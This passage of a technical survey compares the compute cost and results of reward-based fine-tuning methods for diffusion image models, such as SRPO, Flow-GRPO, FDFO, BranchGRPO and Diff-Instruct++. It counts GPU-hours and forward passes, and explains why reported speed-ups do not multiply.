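*ShortFT* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shortens the gradient's path while still reaching the early steps. It uses Hyper-SD, a version of SD1.5 that other researchers had distilled to produce an image in four steps. Hyper-SD follows roughly the same path from noise to image as SD1.5, so one of its large steps can replace a long run of small ones. In the first stage of training, three such shortcuts replace 35 of the 50 steps. If each shortcut takes one network pass, the chain falls to 18 passes, and training needs no recomputation. Later stages restore more of the original steps because the shortcuts get fine details slightly wrong. Only SD1.5 is trained, and it generates its final images in the usual 50 steps.

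Guo and colleagues gave each method six hours on two A800 GPUs, or 12 GPU-hours. One of the methods, DRTune, sends the reward's gradient back to early denoising steps by omitting the part that passes through the network's input.

| Method | Asymmetry (lower is better) | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, original | 0.853 | 20.46 | 26.91 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.418 | 23.35 | 33.13 |
| DRTune | 0.207 | 23.22 | 32.79 |
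| ShortFT | 0.138 | 24.16 | 33.88 |

The differences are small on the two preference scores and large on asymmetry, which measures how far a picture is from mirror symmetry. DRaFT-LV, which trains only on the last step, did worst on asymmetry, and making a picture symmetrical means changing its layout. The best place to cut the chain may therefore depend on whether the reward mainly concerns layout or surface detail. The 12 GPU-hours exclude the compute for distilling Hyper-SD, which ShortFT needs but DRaFT-LV does not.

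### SRPO: ten minutes on 32 processors

The lowest figure for a large model comes from Tencent. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev for 10 minutes on 32 Nvidia H20s, or 5.3 GPU-hours. The H20 is a chip for the Chinese market that is much slower at arithmetic than the H100.

Their method, SRPO, trains on one step at a time but can use early steps as well as late ones. It starts from a finished image x₀ and adds known noise ε, giving xₜ = αₜ x₀ + σₜ ε. The network removes only a small part of the noise, Δσ, and the program subtracts the rest exactly:

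recovered image = (xₜ − Δσ ε_θ(xₜ, c) − (σₜ − Δσ) ε) / αₜ.

Most of the noise removal uses the known noise that was added to the image, so the recovered image is clear enough to score even when xₜ is very noisy. The gradient goes back through a single network pass. Shen and colleagues call this part of the method Direct-Align.

SRPO also changes the reward. It scores the same image twice, once with a desired attribute such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one, and trains on the difference. Any bias that raises both scores equally, such as a general preference for certain colours, cancels out.

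Shen and colleagues compared SRPO with DanceGRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, and with their own implementations of ReFL and DRaFT-LV. All four methods used HPSv2.1 as the reward model. Ten trained annotators and three experts rated images for 500 prompts, with five ratings per prompt.

| Method | H20 GPU-hours | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, original | – | 28.9 | 0.678 | 5.3% |
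| ReFL | 16 | 29.8 | 0.656 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 24 | 29.6 | 0.636 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 480 | 29.7 | 0.585 | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align, ordinary reward | 16 | 29.4 | 0.668 | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0.665 | 29.4% |

ReFL used a thirtieth of DanceGRPO's GPU-hours, and DRaFT-LV used a twentieth. Both ratios are close to the one between AlignProp and DDPO two years earlier. SRPO used about a ninetieth of DanceGRPO's GPU-hours, although the SRPO paper reports a 75-fold advantage.

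The large improvement in human ratings seems to come from the changed reward, since Direct-Align with the ordinary reward did worse than the original model. The improvement also depends on what the raters were asked to judge. Realism was one of their four criteria, and SRPO was the only method that trained for it directly. On 200 photographic prompts, SRPO still did significantly better than the original model with words about realism added to its prompts.

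SRPO takes 25 sampling steps to generate each starting image. It can start from stored photographs instead, which would remove most of the network passes. Shen and colleagues found that using photographs made the results even more realistic.

### Adjoint matching

Most of the methods above maximize the reward and rely on stopping early to keep the model close to its starting point. Adjoint matching aims for the exact solution of the shared objective, in which the original model's probabilities are reweighted by reward. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, showed that simply adding a penalty for divergence does not produce this solution, because the finished image depends on the starting noise. During training, they therefore add so much random noise early in sampling that this dependence disappears. Each update then has three parts:

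1. The current model generates an image in 40 noisy steps, and the program stores the path.
2. The program calculates the reward's slope at the finished image and carries it back along the path, using the matrices of the frozen original model.
3. The trained network learns by ordinary regression. At selected steps, the difference between its velocity and the original model's should equal the slope multiplied by σₜ²/2, where σₜ is the strength of the added noise.

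Using the original model in part 2 leaves out terms that would require more backward passes. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) explains that the result is not generally the true gradient, but that training still has the same optimum. Memory doesn't grow with the length of the chain, because each step in part 3 is a separate training example.

Each image takes about 180 passes through the model: 40 for sampling, about 80 for carrying the gradient back, and 60 for full training on half of the steps. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues measured 156 seconds per update of 40 images on two A100s, so 1,000 updates would take about 87 GPU-hours.

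In return, adjoint matching kept more of the model's variety than DRaFT did. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trained with each method on ImageReward for roughly the same time. On HPSv2, which they had not used for training, the score rose from 17.9 to 24.5 with adjoint matching and to 24.4 with DRaFT at K = 1. A measure of variety fell from 56.5 to 37.2 with adjoint matching and to 27.4 with DRaFT.

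### Which rewards have a usable gradient

All these methods need a differentiable reward. A person's choice, a count of objects and the output of a text-recognition program have no gradient. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to train a neural network to imitate the reward. Some programs can also be rewritten to be differentiable. Clark and colleagues did this with JPEG compression to train a model to produce easily compressed images. They also used an object detector's confidence scores as a reward to add strawberries to bowls of fruit.

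A vision-language judge is differentiable if the reward is the probability of answering "Yes", but the backward pass has to go through the whole judge. For the 7-billion-parameter judge that McAllister and colleagues timed, the backward pass would take about as long as the scoring. Together they would add roughly 10 per cent to the time for last-step training with a 50-step sampler, but with a one-step generator they would take longer than everything else. The judge's weights alone also occupy about 14 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, before any intermediate results.

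Training with a direct gradient also exploits a reward model's flaws quickly, because the gradient points towards whatever raises the score, whether or not people would like the result. Researchers use the same kind of gradient to make images that fool classifiers. Clark and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a model to make pictures of mice that a classifier would label as cats. The animals kept the shape of mice but gained cat-like textures.

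The models trained on ordinary preference rewards eventually produced nearly identical high-scoring images. Multiplying the trained LoRA weights by a number below one, which moves the model part of the way back to the original, worked better than stopping early or penalizing divergence from the original. This scaling needs no further training, whereas each new penalty strength requires another run.

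## What does online reinforcement learning cost?

Online reinforcement learning needs only a score, so it also works with rewards that have no gradient. The current model generates a batch of images, something scores them, and training makes the choices that led to the better images more likely. The updated model then generates the next batch, so generating images uses compute throughout training.

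Most recent methods adapt group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from language-model training that compares several outputs for the same prompt. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that work following Flow-GRPO, an early application to images, has grown rapidly since mid-2025 and has extended to video, speech and 3D models.

### Denoising as a series of actions

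Reinforcement learning has to know how probable an output was before it can make that output more probable, and nobody can compute the probability of a finished diffusion image. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by treating each sampling step as a separate action. Their method is called DDPO. Its sampler adds a little fresh noise at every step:

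xₜ₋₁ = μ_θ(xₜ, c) + sₜ ε.

Here μ_θ is the point computed from the network's prediction, ε is fresh noise and sₜ is the noise strength. Each step is therefore a draw from a Gaussian centred on μ_θ, and the draw's probability density depends only on its distance from μ_θ. The reward comes after the last step and is credited equally to every step.

A raw score says little by itself, because some prompts are easier than others. GRPO therefore generates a group of G images for each prompt and converts each reward rᵢ into an advantage:

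Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Four images with rewards of 20, 21, 22 and 25 have a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. DDPO does nearly the same calculation, using a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt. If every image in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the group and the compute spent on it is wasted. Black and colleagues had this problem with prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original model never got right. Results on these prompts improved only because the model was learning from easier ones at the same time.

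Training compares the current model with the one that generated the images:

ρ = p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / p_old(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c),

and maximizes the average over images and steps of

min(ρ Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) Aᵢ).

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. Once a step's probability has moved that far in the desired direction, the image contributes no further gradient for that step. This allows several updates on one batch of images before the batch becomes too outdated to use.

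At the first update ρ equals 1, and the gradient with respect to μ_θ is Aᵢ ε / sₜ. Training therefore moves the network's prediction towards the random noise added to good images and away from the noise added to bad ones. Most of that noise had no effect on the score, so the useful part emerges only after averaging over many images. This is much of the reason the method needs so much compute.

DDPO trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on rounds of 256 images, with 50 guided steps per image and four updates per round. Guidance had to stay on during training as well as generation, because performance otherwise deteriorated after the first round. Each image therefore takes 100 generation passes and 100 training passes, equivalent to 400 forward passes if each training pass counts as three. Black and colleagues generated and trained on 50,000 images in about four hours on 32 of Google's TPU chips (a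 "v4-64" slice), or 128 chip-hours. This is about three times as much per image as DRaFT-LV took on the same type of chip, compared with the ratio of 3.6 expected from the pass counts. The 128 chip-hours exclude a separate machine with eight A100s that ran a vision-language model for one reward.

### Adding noise to a deterministic sampler

Flow-matching models normally add no fresh noise during sampling, so the prompt and starting noise determine the whole path. This causes two problems for GRPO. The ratio ρ takes a lot of compute to calculate when each step has only one possible outcome. Training also explores few alternatives, because images for the same prompt can differ only through their starting noise.

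*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved both problems by adding noise at each step and adjusting the velocity to compensate, so that the images at every noise level keep the same overall distribution. With 40 sampling steps, images look the same with or without the added noise. But the strength of the noise has to suit the task. On text rendering, learning was slow at a setting of 0.1 and fastest at about 0.7. Far stronger noise spoiled the images so much that they earned no reward, and training failed.

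Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a separate run, it raised the accuracy of text in images from 59 to 92 per cent. GenEval's own checker supplied the reward and its scripts generated the training prompts, although Liu and colleagues removed the test prompts from the training set. The GenEval result therefore measures how well the method can maximize a given reward.

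The Flow-GRPO paper reports training on 24 Nvidia A800s, but gives GPU-hours only as an axis on its learning curves, without a total. In the comparison with GDRO described earlier, Flow-GRPO took about 250 A100 GPU-hours to train FLUX.1-dev on GenEval.

Flow-GRPO uses extra compute to limit the side effects of training, by penalising the model for diverging from the original. Without the penalty, the GenEval score still reached 95 per cent, but DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, DeQA was 4.01. The penalty requires extra passes through the original model, and training with it took longer to reach the same reward.

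In *DanceGRPO*, from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea with several changes. They generate 12 images for each of 32 prompts per round and start all 12 from the same noise. They leave out the divergence penalty because they found that it made little difference. On FLUX.1-dev, each image takes 25 sampling steps, and they train on a random 60 per cent of those steps. They used 32 H800 GPUs for flow-based models but give no total time. Shen and colleagues' run of DanceGRPO, described in the previous section, took 480 H20 GPU-hours.

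Training FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the only reward raised its HPSv2.1 score from 30.4 to 37.2 but lowered its GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561. Training with CLIP as a second reward raised HPSv2.1 less, to 34.3, but increased GenEval to 0.687.

Xue and colleagues also tried generating up to 256 images per prompt and training on only the eight best and eight worst. The model improved faster per update, but using 256 images per prompt meant generating 16 times as many as with a group of 16. They left this option off by default.

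### The cost of one epoch

NVIDIA's finite difference flow optimization (FDFO), the method behind the H200 timings in the first section, makes a convenient worked example. In each epoch, McAllister and colleagues generate a pair of images for each of 432 prompts, in 40 steps per image:

432 × 2 × 40 = 34,560 generation passes.

Training then uses every one of those steps once, which takes another 34,560 passes, each with a backward pass. Counting a training pass as three forward passes, the epoch costs the equivalent of 138,240 forward passes, or 160 per image. The same count for the other methods gives:

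| Method | Generation passes per image | Training passes per image | Total in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, 50 guided steps | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| FDFO, 40 steps | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| Flow-GRPO, 40 steps | 40 | 39 | 157 |
| DanceGRPO on FLUX.1-dev, 25 steps | 25 | 15 | 70 |
| FDFO, 10 steps | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Flow-GRPO, 10 steps | 10 | 9 | 37 |

All rows except DDPO's assume no guidance, which would double them, and no row includes a reference model or the saving from LoRA.

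A 40-step FDFO epoch took 0.45 H200 GPU-hours. McAllister and colleagues judged that image quality peaked at around 200 epochs, after about 90 GPU-hours. Flow-GRPO uses almost the same number of passes per epoch, but its images kept improving until around epoch 500. Reaching that epoch would take 380 GPU-hours at the measured speed of its official code, or about 217 with the code's overhead removed.

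### Learning from pairs of images

FDFO saves compute by extracting a clearer signal from each image. It generates two images from the same starting noise and adds a small amount of different noise along the way. The results usually share a layout but differ in some details. If A and B are the two finished images, the method calculates

Δx = B − A and ΔR = R(B) − R(A),

and trains the velocities at every step of both paths to move in the direction

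ΔR Δx / ‖Δx‖²,

where ‖Δx‖ is the root-mean-square size of the difference. When B scores higher, this direction leads from A to B. When A scores higher, ΔR is negative and the direction reverses, so it always leads from the worse image to the better one.

Suppose the prompt asks for three apples, and picture A shows two while picture B shows three. Flow-GRPO would pull each step of B's path towards the noise added at that step. McAllister and colleagues estimate that close to half of these per-step updates may work against the reward. FDFO instead pulls every step towards the visible difference between the pictures, including the third apple. The update also includes irrelevant differences, but it no longer contains an independent random direction for each step.

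The name comes from finite differences, a way to estimate a slope by comparing a function's values at nearby points. For a small random change e with variance σ² in each direction,

average of (R(x + e) − R(x)) e ≈ σ² ∇R(x).

Multiplying each reward difference by the corresponding image difference and averaging the products therefore gives the direction in which the reward rises, without a derivative of the reward. McAllister and colleagues derive a version of this result for images that have passed through the sampler. The sampler distorts the estimated direction, but they argue that following it normally still increases the reward. Their method also assumes that a change that improves the finished image will have a similar effect when made at an earlier, noisier step. This assumption can fail, but image-editing methods rely on it with good results.

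Dividing by ‖Δx‖² corrects for the size of the difference between the two images. Images that differ more usually also have a larger reward gap, so the size would count twice in the raw product, and a few very different pairs would dominate the update.

#### Which changes mattered

McAllister and colleagues started from Flow-GRPO and added their changes one at a time. They measured prompt-following with OneIG-Bench, which they did not use for training, both after 200 epochs and at each version's best point.

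| Version | At 200 epochs | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.06 | 79.56 |
| + new method of adding noise | 76.74 | 82.94 |
| + updates from image differences | 82.14 | 83.07 |
| + same starting noise within a group | 81.11 | 83.95 |
| + two images for each of more prompts (full FDFO) | 82.13 | 84.25 |
| FDFO without dividing by ‖Δx‖² | 79.74 | 80.78 |
| FDFO with the reward model's true gradient | 81.47 | 83.73 |
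| FDFO with that gradient sent back through the sampler | 66.69 | 68.78 |

At 200 epochs, the new way of adding noise accounts for about half of the improvement over Flow-GRPO. It changes only the sampler, so other GRPO methods could adopt it. Flow-GRPO's sampler adds noise without fully correcting the noise level it passes to the network, and the error builds up over many steps. The new sampler first moves to a slightly cleaner image than the schedule requires, then adds exactly enough noise to return to the right level.

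The last two rows compare reinforcement learning with direct gradients. Replacing ΔR Δx with the reward model's actual gradient at the finished image brought no benefit. Sending that gradient back through all the sampling steps worked much worse than the original Flow-GRPO, which is consistent with the poor results for full-length gradients in the previous section.

#### How much faster is it?

McAllister and colleagues trained FDFO and Flow-GRPO on a combination of PickScore and the vision-language judge, and measured the H200 time each needed to reach a set reward. FDFO was 19 times as fast as Flow-GRPO with 40 sampling steps, and five times as fast when both methods were cut to 10 steps.

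These ratios compare elapsed time, so they include the overhead of Flow-GRPO's official code, which made its epochs 1.68 times as long as FDFO's at 40 steps and 1.60 times as long at 10. With the overhead removed from both programs, FDFO's advantage is about 11-fold at 40 steps and 3-fold at 10.

FDFO's advantage over Flow-GRPO depends on the reward. On PickScore alone, which is easy to optimize, Flow-GRPO came close to FDFO's final score but took much longer. On the vision-language judge, it fell well behind. The main runs of both methods omitted guidance and the divergence penalty, which Flow-GRPO's default settings include. The penalty may matter less for a method with cleaner updates, but both methods lost variety at about the same rate for a given gain in reward.

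#### A person in place of the reward model

FDFO requires only a judgement of which of two images is better, which made the four-hour hand-labelling experiment mentioned earlier possible. The person made 3,200 comparisons over 50 rounds of training, or about 64 per round. At 40 steps per image, the computation would take about three H200 GPU-hours, less than the time the person spent labelling.

The samples changed visibly over the 50 rounds, which suggests that one person can steer a model within an afternoon. However, the trial relied on one researcher's preferences and had no benchmark scores or independent raters, so it does not show whether other people would prefer the results. McAllister and colleagues say that four hours would have been far too little time for a method like Flow-GRPO.

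### Generating or training on fewer steps

The simplest way to reduce compute is to generate rougher images during training. Liu and colleagues generated Flow-GRPO's training images in 10 steps instead of 40, but kept 40 steps for using the trained model. Images made in 10 noisy steps have blurred details and shifted colours, but GRPO only has to rank them against others made the same way. Training became more than four times as fast on all three tasks, with the same final reward. Using five steps brought no consistent further gain and sometimes slowed training.

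Another approach is to generate every step but train on only some of them. Xue and colleagues found that DanceGRPO could skip a random 40 per cent of steps in training without losing performance, but Li, Cui and colleagues (2025) found in *MixGRPO* that training on smaller random subsets severely reduced performance.

MixGRPO adds noise only within a short window of consecutive steps, trains only on those, and keeps the other steps deterministic. The window starts at the noisy end of the path, where the model sets the layout, and slides towards the clean end as training proceeds. Differences between the images then come from the steps being trained, which makes it easier to credit the right steps. Moving the window in order worked better than choosing steps at random, though a window fixed on the early steps was competitive.

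On FLUX.1-dev, MixGRPO took nearly 50 per cent less training time than DanceGRPO with its official settings and reached a higher ImageReward score (1.629 compared with 1.436). A faster variant, MixGRPO-Flash, reduced training time by 71 per cent. It uses a sampler that needs fewer passes for the deterministic steps after the window of noisy steps. Using this sampler before the window would not work, because the added noise would amplify its errors and degrade the images that the reward model scores.

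### Sharing steps between images

If all the images for a prompt start from the same noise, they can share their first steps, which the model then computes only once. *BranchGRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with one path and splits every path in two at four points, giving 16 images after 20 steps. Generating the images separately would take 320 network passes, while branching takes about 219. The saving is only about a third because the branches have to separate fairly early to produce usefully different images.

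The tree also helps assign credit. BranchGRPO gives each branch a reward averaged over all the images that grew from it, then compares branches at the same depth. If every image from one branch scores well, the decision at that split was probably good. *TreeGRPO* (2025) similarly passes the final rewards back through the tree to give each denoising action its own advantage. It adds noise only in windows where paths divide and keeps the shared stretches deterministic.

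BranchGRPO can reduce training further by skipping the backward pass for selected depths or images, while still using all of them to calculate the advantages. A hybrid version, BranchGRPO-Mix, trains on even fewer steps. The BranchGRPO experiments timed all these methods on FLUX.1-dev with 16 H200s, so predictions based on pass counts can be checked against real times. The predictions below scale DanceGRPO's 698 seconds by the number of passes, again counting a training pass as three.

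| Method | Generation passes | Training passes | Predicted seconds | Measured seconds | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO, all steps | 20 | 20 | – | 698 | 36.0 |
| DanceGRPO, 60% of steps | 20 | 12 | 489 | 469 | 35.3 |
| MixGRPO | 20 | 5 | 305 | 289 | 35.9 |
| BranchGRPO, no pruning | 13.7 | 13.7 | 477 | 493 | 36.3 |
| BranchGRPO, some depths skipped | 13.7 | 8.6 | 345 | 314 | 36.9 |
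| BranchGRPO-Mix | 13.7 | 4.3 | 231 | 148 | 36.3 |

The original FLUX.1-dev scored 31.3. Pass counts predict most of the measured times to within about 10 per cent, but BranchGRPO-Mix ran 4.7 times as fast as DanceGRPO, where its pass count predicts only three times. Some of that speedup must come from something else, such as how the program schedules its work.

The quality scores differ little, and HPSv2.1 is one of the preference measures these methods optimise. The table is also evidence against the claim that DanceGRPO can skip 40 per cent of its steps without harm. Its score fell slightly when it did, and Li and colleagues describe its training as unstable.

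These runs still use a lot of compute. If each of the 300 optimizer steps took one timed iteration, full DanceGRPO used about 930 H200 GPU-hours and BranchGRPO-Mix about 200.

### Training on the ordinary denoising loss

Methods that assign a probability to each sampling step have to train on the steps the model actually took. DiffusionNFT, AWM, DGPO and V-GRPO avoid this by using the ordinary denoising loss. They still generate and score images, but then, much as in offline training, they add new noise to each finished image and train the network to remove it. The reward determines how much weight the image gets and, in methods that weight by advantage, whether training moves the model towards or away from it.

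The number of training passes then no longer depends on the number of sampling steps. With 40 steps to generate an image and one noise level for training, each image takes the equivalent of 43 forward passes instead of 160. With 10 steps, it takes 13 instead of 40. Each additional noise level adds three passes. The sampler also doesn't need to add noise, so any fast deterministic sampler works, and the program can discard the intermediate steps. Most of the remaining compute is then spent on generating images.

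Early results with this approach were poor. Black and colleagues tested reward-weighted regression, which applies the denoising loss to the model's own images and gives high-scoring ones more weight. It did worse than DDPO on every reward they tried, even with more frequent rounds of new images. They attribute this to the loss being only a rough substitute for an image's true probability. The weights in reward-weighted regression are also never negative, so the model can't learn directly what to avoid. Liu and colleagues likewise found that reward-weighted regression failed to improve over time. However, an online version of DPO, which uses the best and worst image in each group, came second to Flow-GRPO.

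Newer methods address some of these weaknesses, but McAllister and colleagues note that methods of this kind, including AWM, rely on strong regularization to keep image training stable. Regularization that compares the model with a reference adds at least one forward pass for each training pass. In the 40-step example, that would raise the total from 43 to 44, so the saving would remain. The larger uncertainty is how many images a method needs to reach a given quality, which a count of passes per image doesn't measure.

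### Why the speed-ups do not multiply

The published speed-ups use different baselines and measure different things:

| Method | Speed-up | Compared with | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, 10 steps | over 4× | Flow-GRPO, 40 steps | time to a similar reward |
| FDFO, 40 steps | 19× | Flow-GRPO, 40 steps, official code | time to a set reward |
| FDFO, 10 steps | 5× | Flow-GRPO, 10 steps, official code | time to a set reward |
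| MixGRPO | nearly 2× | DanceGRPO, official settings | training time |
| MixGRPO-Flash | 3.4× | DanceGRPO, official settings | training time |
| BranchGRPO, some depths skipped | 2.2× | DanceGRPO, all steps | time per iteration |
| BranchGRPO, some depths skipped | 1.5× | DanceGRPO, 60% of steps | time per iteration |
| BranchGRPO-Mix | 4.7× | DanceGRPO, all steps | time per iteration |

A reported speed-up can depend heavily on the baseline. BranchGRPO-Mix is 4.7 times as fast as DanceGRPO trained on all steps, 3.2 times as fast as DanceGRPO trained on 60 per cent of them, and about twice as fast as MixGRPO. A speed-up per iteration applies to the whole run only if both methods need the same number of iterations.

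Many of the savings also overlap, so their speed-ups cannot simply be multiplied. For example, a method that generates an image in 20 steps and trains on all of them costs 20 + 60 = 80 forward passes. Training on only five steps reduces this to 35, a speed-up of 2.3. Generating in 10 steps and training on all 10 reduces it to 40, a speed-up of 2. Multiplying the two would suggest a speed-up of 4.6, but generating in 10 steps and training on five costs 25 passes, a speed-up of 3.2. Training on even fewer steps cannot bring the total below the cost of generation.

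Multiplying the speedups from two techniques can greatly overestimate their combined speedup. Cutting the number of steps from 40 to 10 made Flow-GRPO about four times as fast, and FDFO is 19 times as fast as Flow-GRPO when both use 40 steps, which multiplies to a factor of 76. But at 10 steps FDFO is only five times as fast as Flow-GRPO. If the fourfold gain also holds for the reward used in that comparison, 10-step FDFO is about 20 times as fast as 40-step Flow-GRPO, barely more than the factor of 19 that FDFO achieves at 40 steps.

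## How does distillation-based alignment work, and what does it cost?

Methods that train a diffusion model on its own images need 10 to 50 sampling steps to generate each image, which limits how far their compute can be reduced. A one-step generator needs only one pass. Backpropagating the reward through that single pass also avoids the memory demands and unstable gradients of backpropagating through many sampling steps.

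However, one-step generation makes the penalty for divergence harder to compute. Reinforcement learning can treat each sampling step of a diffusion model as a draw from a known Gaussian, but a one-step generator turns noise straight into a picture whose probability nobody can compute. Distillation faces the same problem, because training a student to match a teacher's output distribution means comparing two distributions whose probabilities are both unknown. Diff-Instruct++ (DI++), which Luo proposed in 2024, adds a reward to a distillation technique that solves this problem.

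### Three networks

Distribution-matching distillation compares the slopes of the two distributions instead of their probabilities. The score function of a distribution p is

s(x) = ∇ₓ log p(x),

the direction in which a small change to image x would raise its probability fastest. (It has nothing to do with the scores that reward models give.) A diffusion model provides this function at every noise level. If xₜ is a clean image plus noise of standard deviation t, and D(xₜ) is a well-trained network's prediction of the clean image, then

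s(xₜ) = (D(xₜ) − xₜ) / t².

Training uses three networks. The teacher is the pre-trained diffusion model, which stays frozen, and the student is the one-step generator. The assistant is a second diffusion model that starts as a copy of the teacher and trains continually on the student's images, so that its score function approximates that of the student's distribution. The difference between the assistant's and the teacher's predictions shows how the student's images should change.

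A simple example shows why the assistant is necessary. Suppose each image were a single number, and the teacher's outputs had a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the student's outputs had mean m and the same variance, the student's score function would be −(x − m) and the teacher's would be −x. The student's score minus the teacher's would be m everywhere, and training would move every output in the opposite direction, back towards the teacher's mean. If the student had the right mean but a variance of 1/4, its score function would be −4x. The difference would be −3x, and training would spread the outputs out. Following the teacher's score function alone would pull every output to 0, the most probable value, and an image generator trained that way would lose its variety.

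### The gradient of Diff-Instruct++

DI++ starts from the objective that most alignment methods share, written here as a loss to minimize:

L(θ) = E[−r(x, c)] + β KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref), with x = g_θ(z, c).

Here g_θ is the student with weights θ, z is random noise and c is the prompt. The divergence is the average of log p_θ(x) − log p_ref(x) over the student's images. Changing the weights affects this average in two ways: it moves each image, and it changes the function p_θ. The second effect averages out to zero, because probabilities always add up to one:

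E[∂ log p_θ(x) / ∂θ] = ∫ ∂p_θ(x)/∂θ dx = ∂/∂θ ∫ p_θ(x) dx = ∂1/∂θ = 0.

Only the first effect remains, and it involves score functions but no probabilities:

gradient = E[(−∇ₓ r(x, c) + β (s_θ(x) − s_ref(x))) ∂x/∂θ].

In the one-dimensional example, if the reward rose by a for every unit of x, the bracket would become −a + βm. Training would stop at m = a/β, where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the teacher.

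Score functions are hard to estimate for clean images, which occupy only a thin slice of the space of all possible pixel values. Luo therefore adds noise to the student's images and compares the two distributions at many noise levels:

gradient = E[−∇r(x₀, c) ∂x₀/∂θ + β w(t) (s_ψ(xₜ, c) − s_ref(xₜ, c)) ∂xₜ/∂θ].

The assistant, with weights ψ, now supplies the student's score function, and w(t) is the weight given to each noise level. In practice, Luo omits β and multiplies the reward by a reward scale α, so a large α has the same effect as a small β.

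For clean images, DI++ amounts to ordinary distillation from a hypothetical teacher whose outputs already reflect the reward. This teacher is the exact solution of the shared objective, the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r/β), and its score function is s_ref + ∇r/β. Substituting that score function into the gradient gives β times the difference between the student's score function and the teacher's.

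Training alternates between two updates:

1. The student generates a batch of images. The program adds noise to them, and the assistant learns to remove it, using the ordinary denoising loss. This update can run several times before the next one.
2. The student generates another batch, and the program adds noise again. The teacher and the assistant each predict the clean images. The program treats the difference between their predictions as a constant, adds the reward's gradient and sends the sum back through the student.

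Neither update uses any real images, only prompts. Luo took these from a set of 10 million captions.

### Ten passes per image

With one assistant update for each student update, as in Luo's example code, the network passes add up as follows:

| Update | Work | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Student generates an image | 1 |
| Assistant | Assistant trains on it | 3 |
| Student | Student generates an image and trains | 3 |
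| Student | Teacher predicts, with and without the prompt | 2 |
| Student | Assistant predicts | 1 |
| Total | | 10 |

By the same count, DDPO takes 400 passes per image, FDFO with 40 steps takes 160, and sending a gradient through only the last of 50 guided steps takes about 104. Diffusion-DPO takes four, but it uses stored images.

The total is 4K + 6, where K is the number of assistant updates for each student update. DMD2, a widely used distillation method introduced in *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (2024), uses five assistant updates, for a total of 26. *DMAD* (2026), an alternative method, needs only one.

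Reward scoring is no longer a minor part of the compute either, because the gradient has to go back through both the reward model and the decoder. Based on McAllister and colleagues' timings for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, decoding an image, scoring it with PickScore and backpropagating through both would take about 60 milliseconds, compared with 132 milliseconds for ten passes through the image model. The reward would therefore increase the compute by nearly half.

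Memory is another constraint, because the processors have to hold the student, teacher, assistant, decoder and reward model at once. The optimizer also stores two extra numbers for every weight of the student and the assistant.

### Guidance as a hidden reward

The teacher makes two predictions in the second update because of classifier-free guidance. Luo proved that distilling from a guided teacher is itself a form of reward maximization. The reward is

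r(x₀, c) = ∫ w(t) log(p_ref(xₜ | c) / p_ref(xₜ)) dt,

which compares how probable the noisy picture is with the prompt and without it. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals p_ref(c | xₜ) / p_ref(c). A picture therefore earns a high reward if someone who knew the teacher's distribution could easily infer the prompt from it.

The proof takes a few lines. At each noise level, the slope of this reward is s_ref(xₜ, c) − s_ref(xₜ), the same difference that guidance exaggerates. Putting it into the DI++ gradient gives

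−(s_ref(xₜ, c) − s_ref(xₜ)) + β (s_ψ(xₜ, c) − s_ref(xₜ, c)) = β (s_ψ(xₜ, c) − s̃(xₜ, c)),

where

s̃(xₜ, c) = s_ref(xₜ) + (1 + 1/β)(s_ref(xₜ, c) − s_ref(xₜ)).

This is the formula for guidance with weight ω = 1 + 1/β. A weight of 4.5 corresponds to β = 0.29. A weight of 1, which means no guidance, corresponds to an infinitely strong penalty, so the reward has no effect.

Luo extends the result to ordinary sampling, describing guidance as preference alignment without training. The equivalence is looser there, because the guided score functions at different noise levels do not generally belong to a single distribution of images. It is exact for distillation, so a model distilled with guidance shouldn't be counted as unaligned. Luo's initial distillation used a guidance weight of 4.5 throughout, so the generator had already been through one round of reward maximization before the alignment stage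 began. Maximizing this hidden reward requires one extra teacher pass per image and no reward model, but the student can't learn anything about people's preferences that the teacher hasn't already learned from captioned images.

### What Luo's runs cost

Luo's main experiment used PixArt-α, a model with 0.6 billion weights that makes 512 × 512 pictures. The distillation that preceded alignment took 192 A100 GPU-hours. Aligning the best model took another 192, according to an appendix to the paper, for a total of 384 GPU-hours, or 16 GPU-days.

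The hardware for the alignment stage is uncertain. The appendix text gives four A100s for both stages, but the table of settings lists four H800s for alignment. An H800 has up to 3.2 times the arithmetic speed of an A100, so two days on four of them could equal about 600 A100-hours. The total would then be as high as 34 A100-days. If each of Luo's five alignment runs took as long as the best one, together they used 960 GPU-hours.

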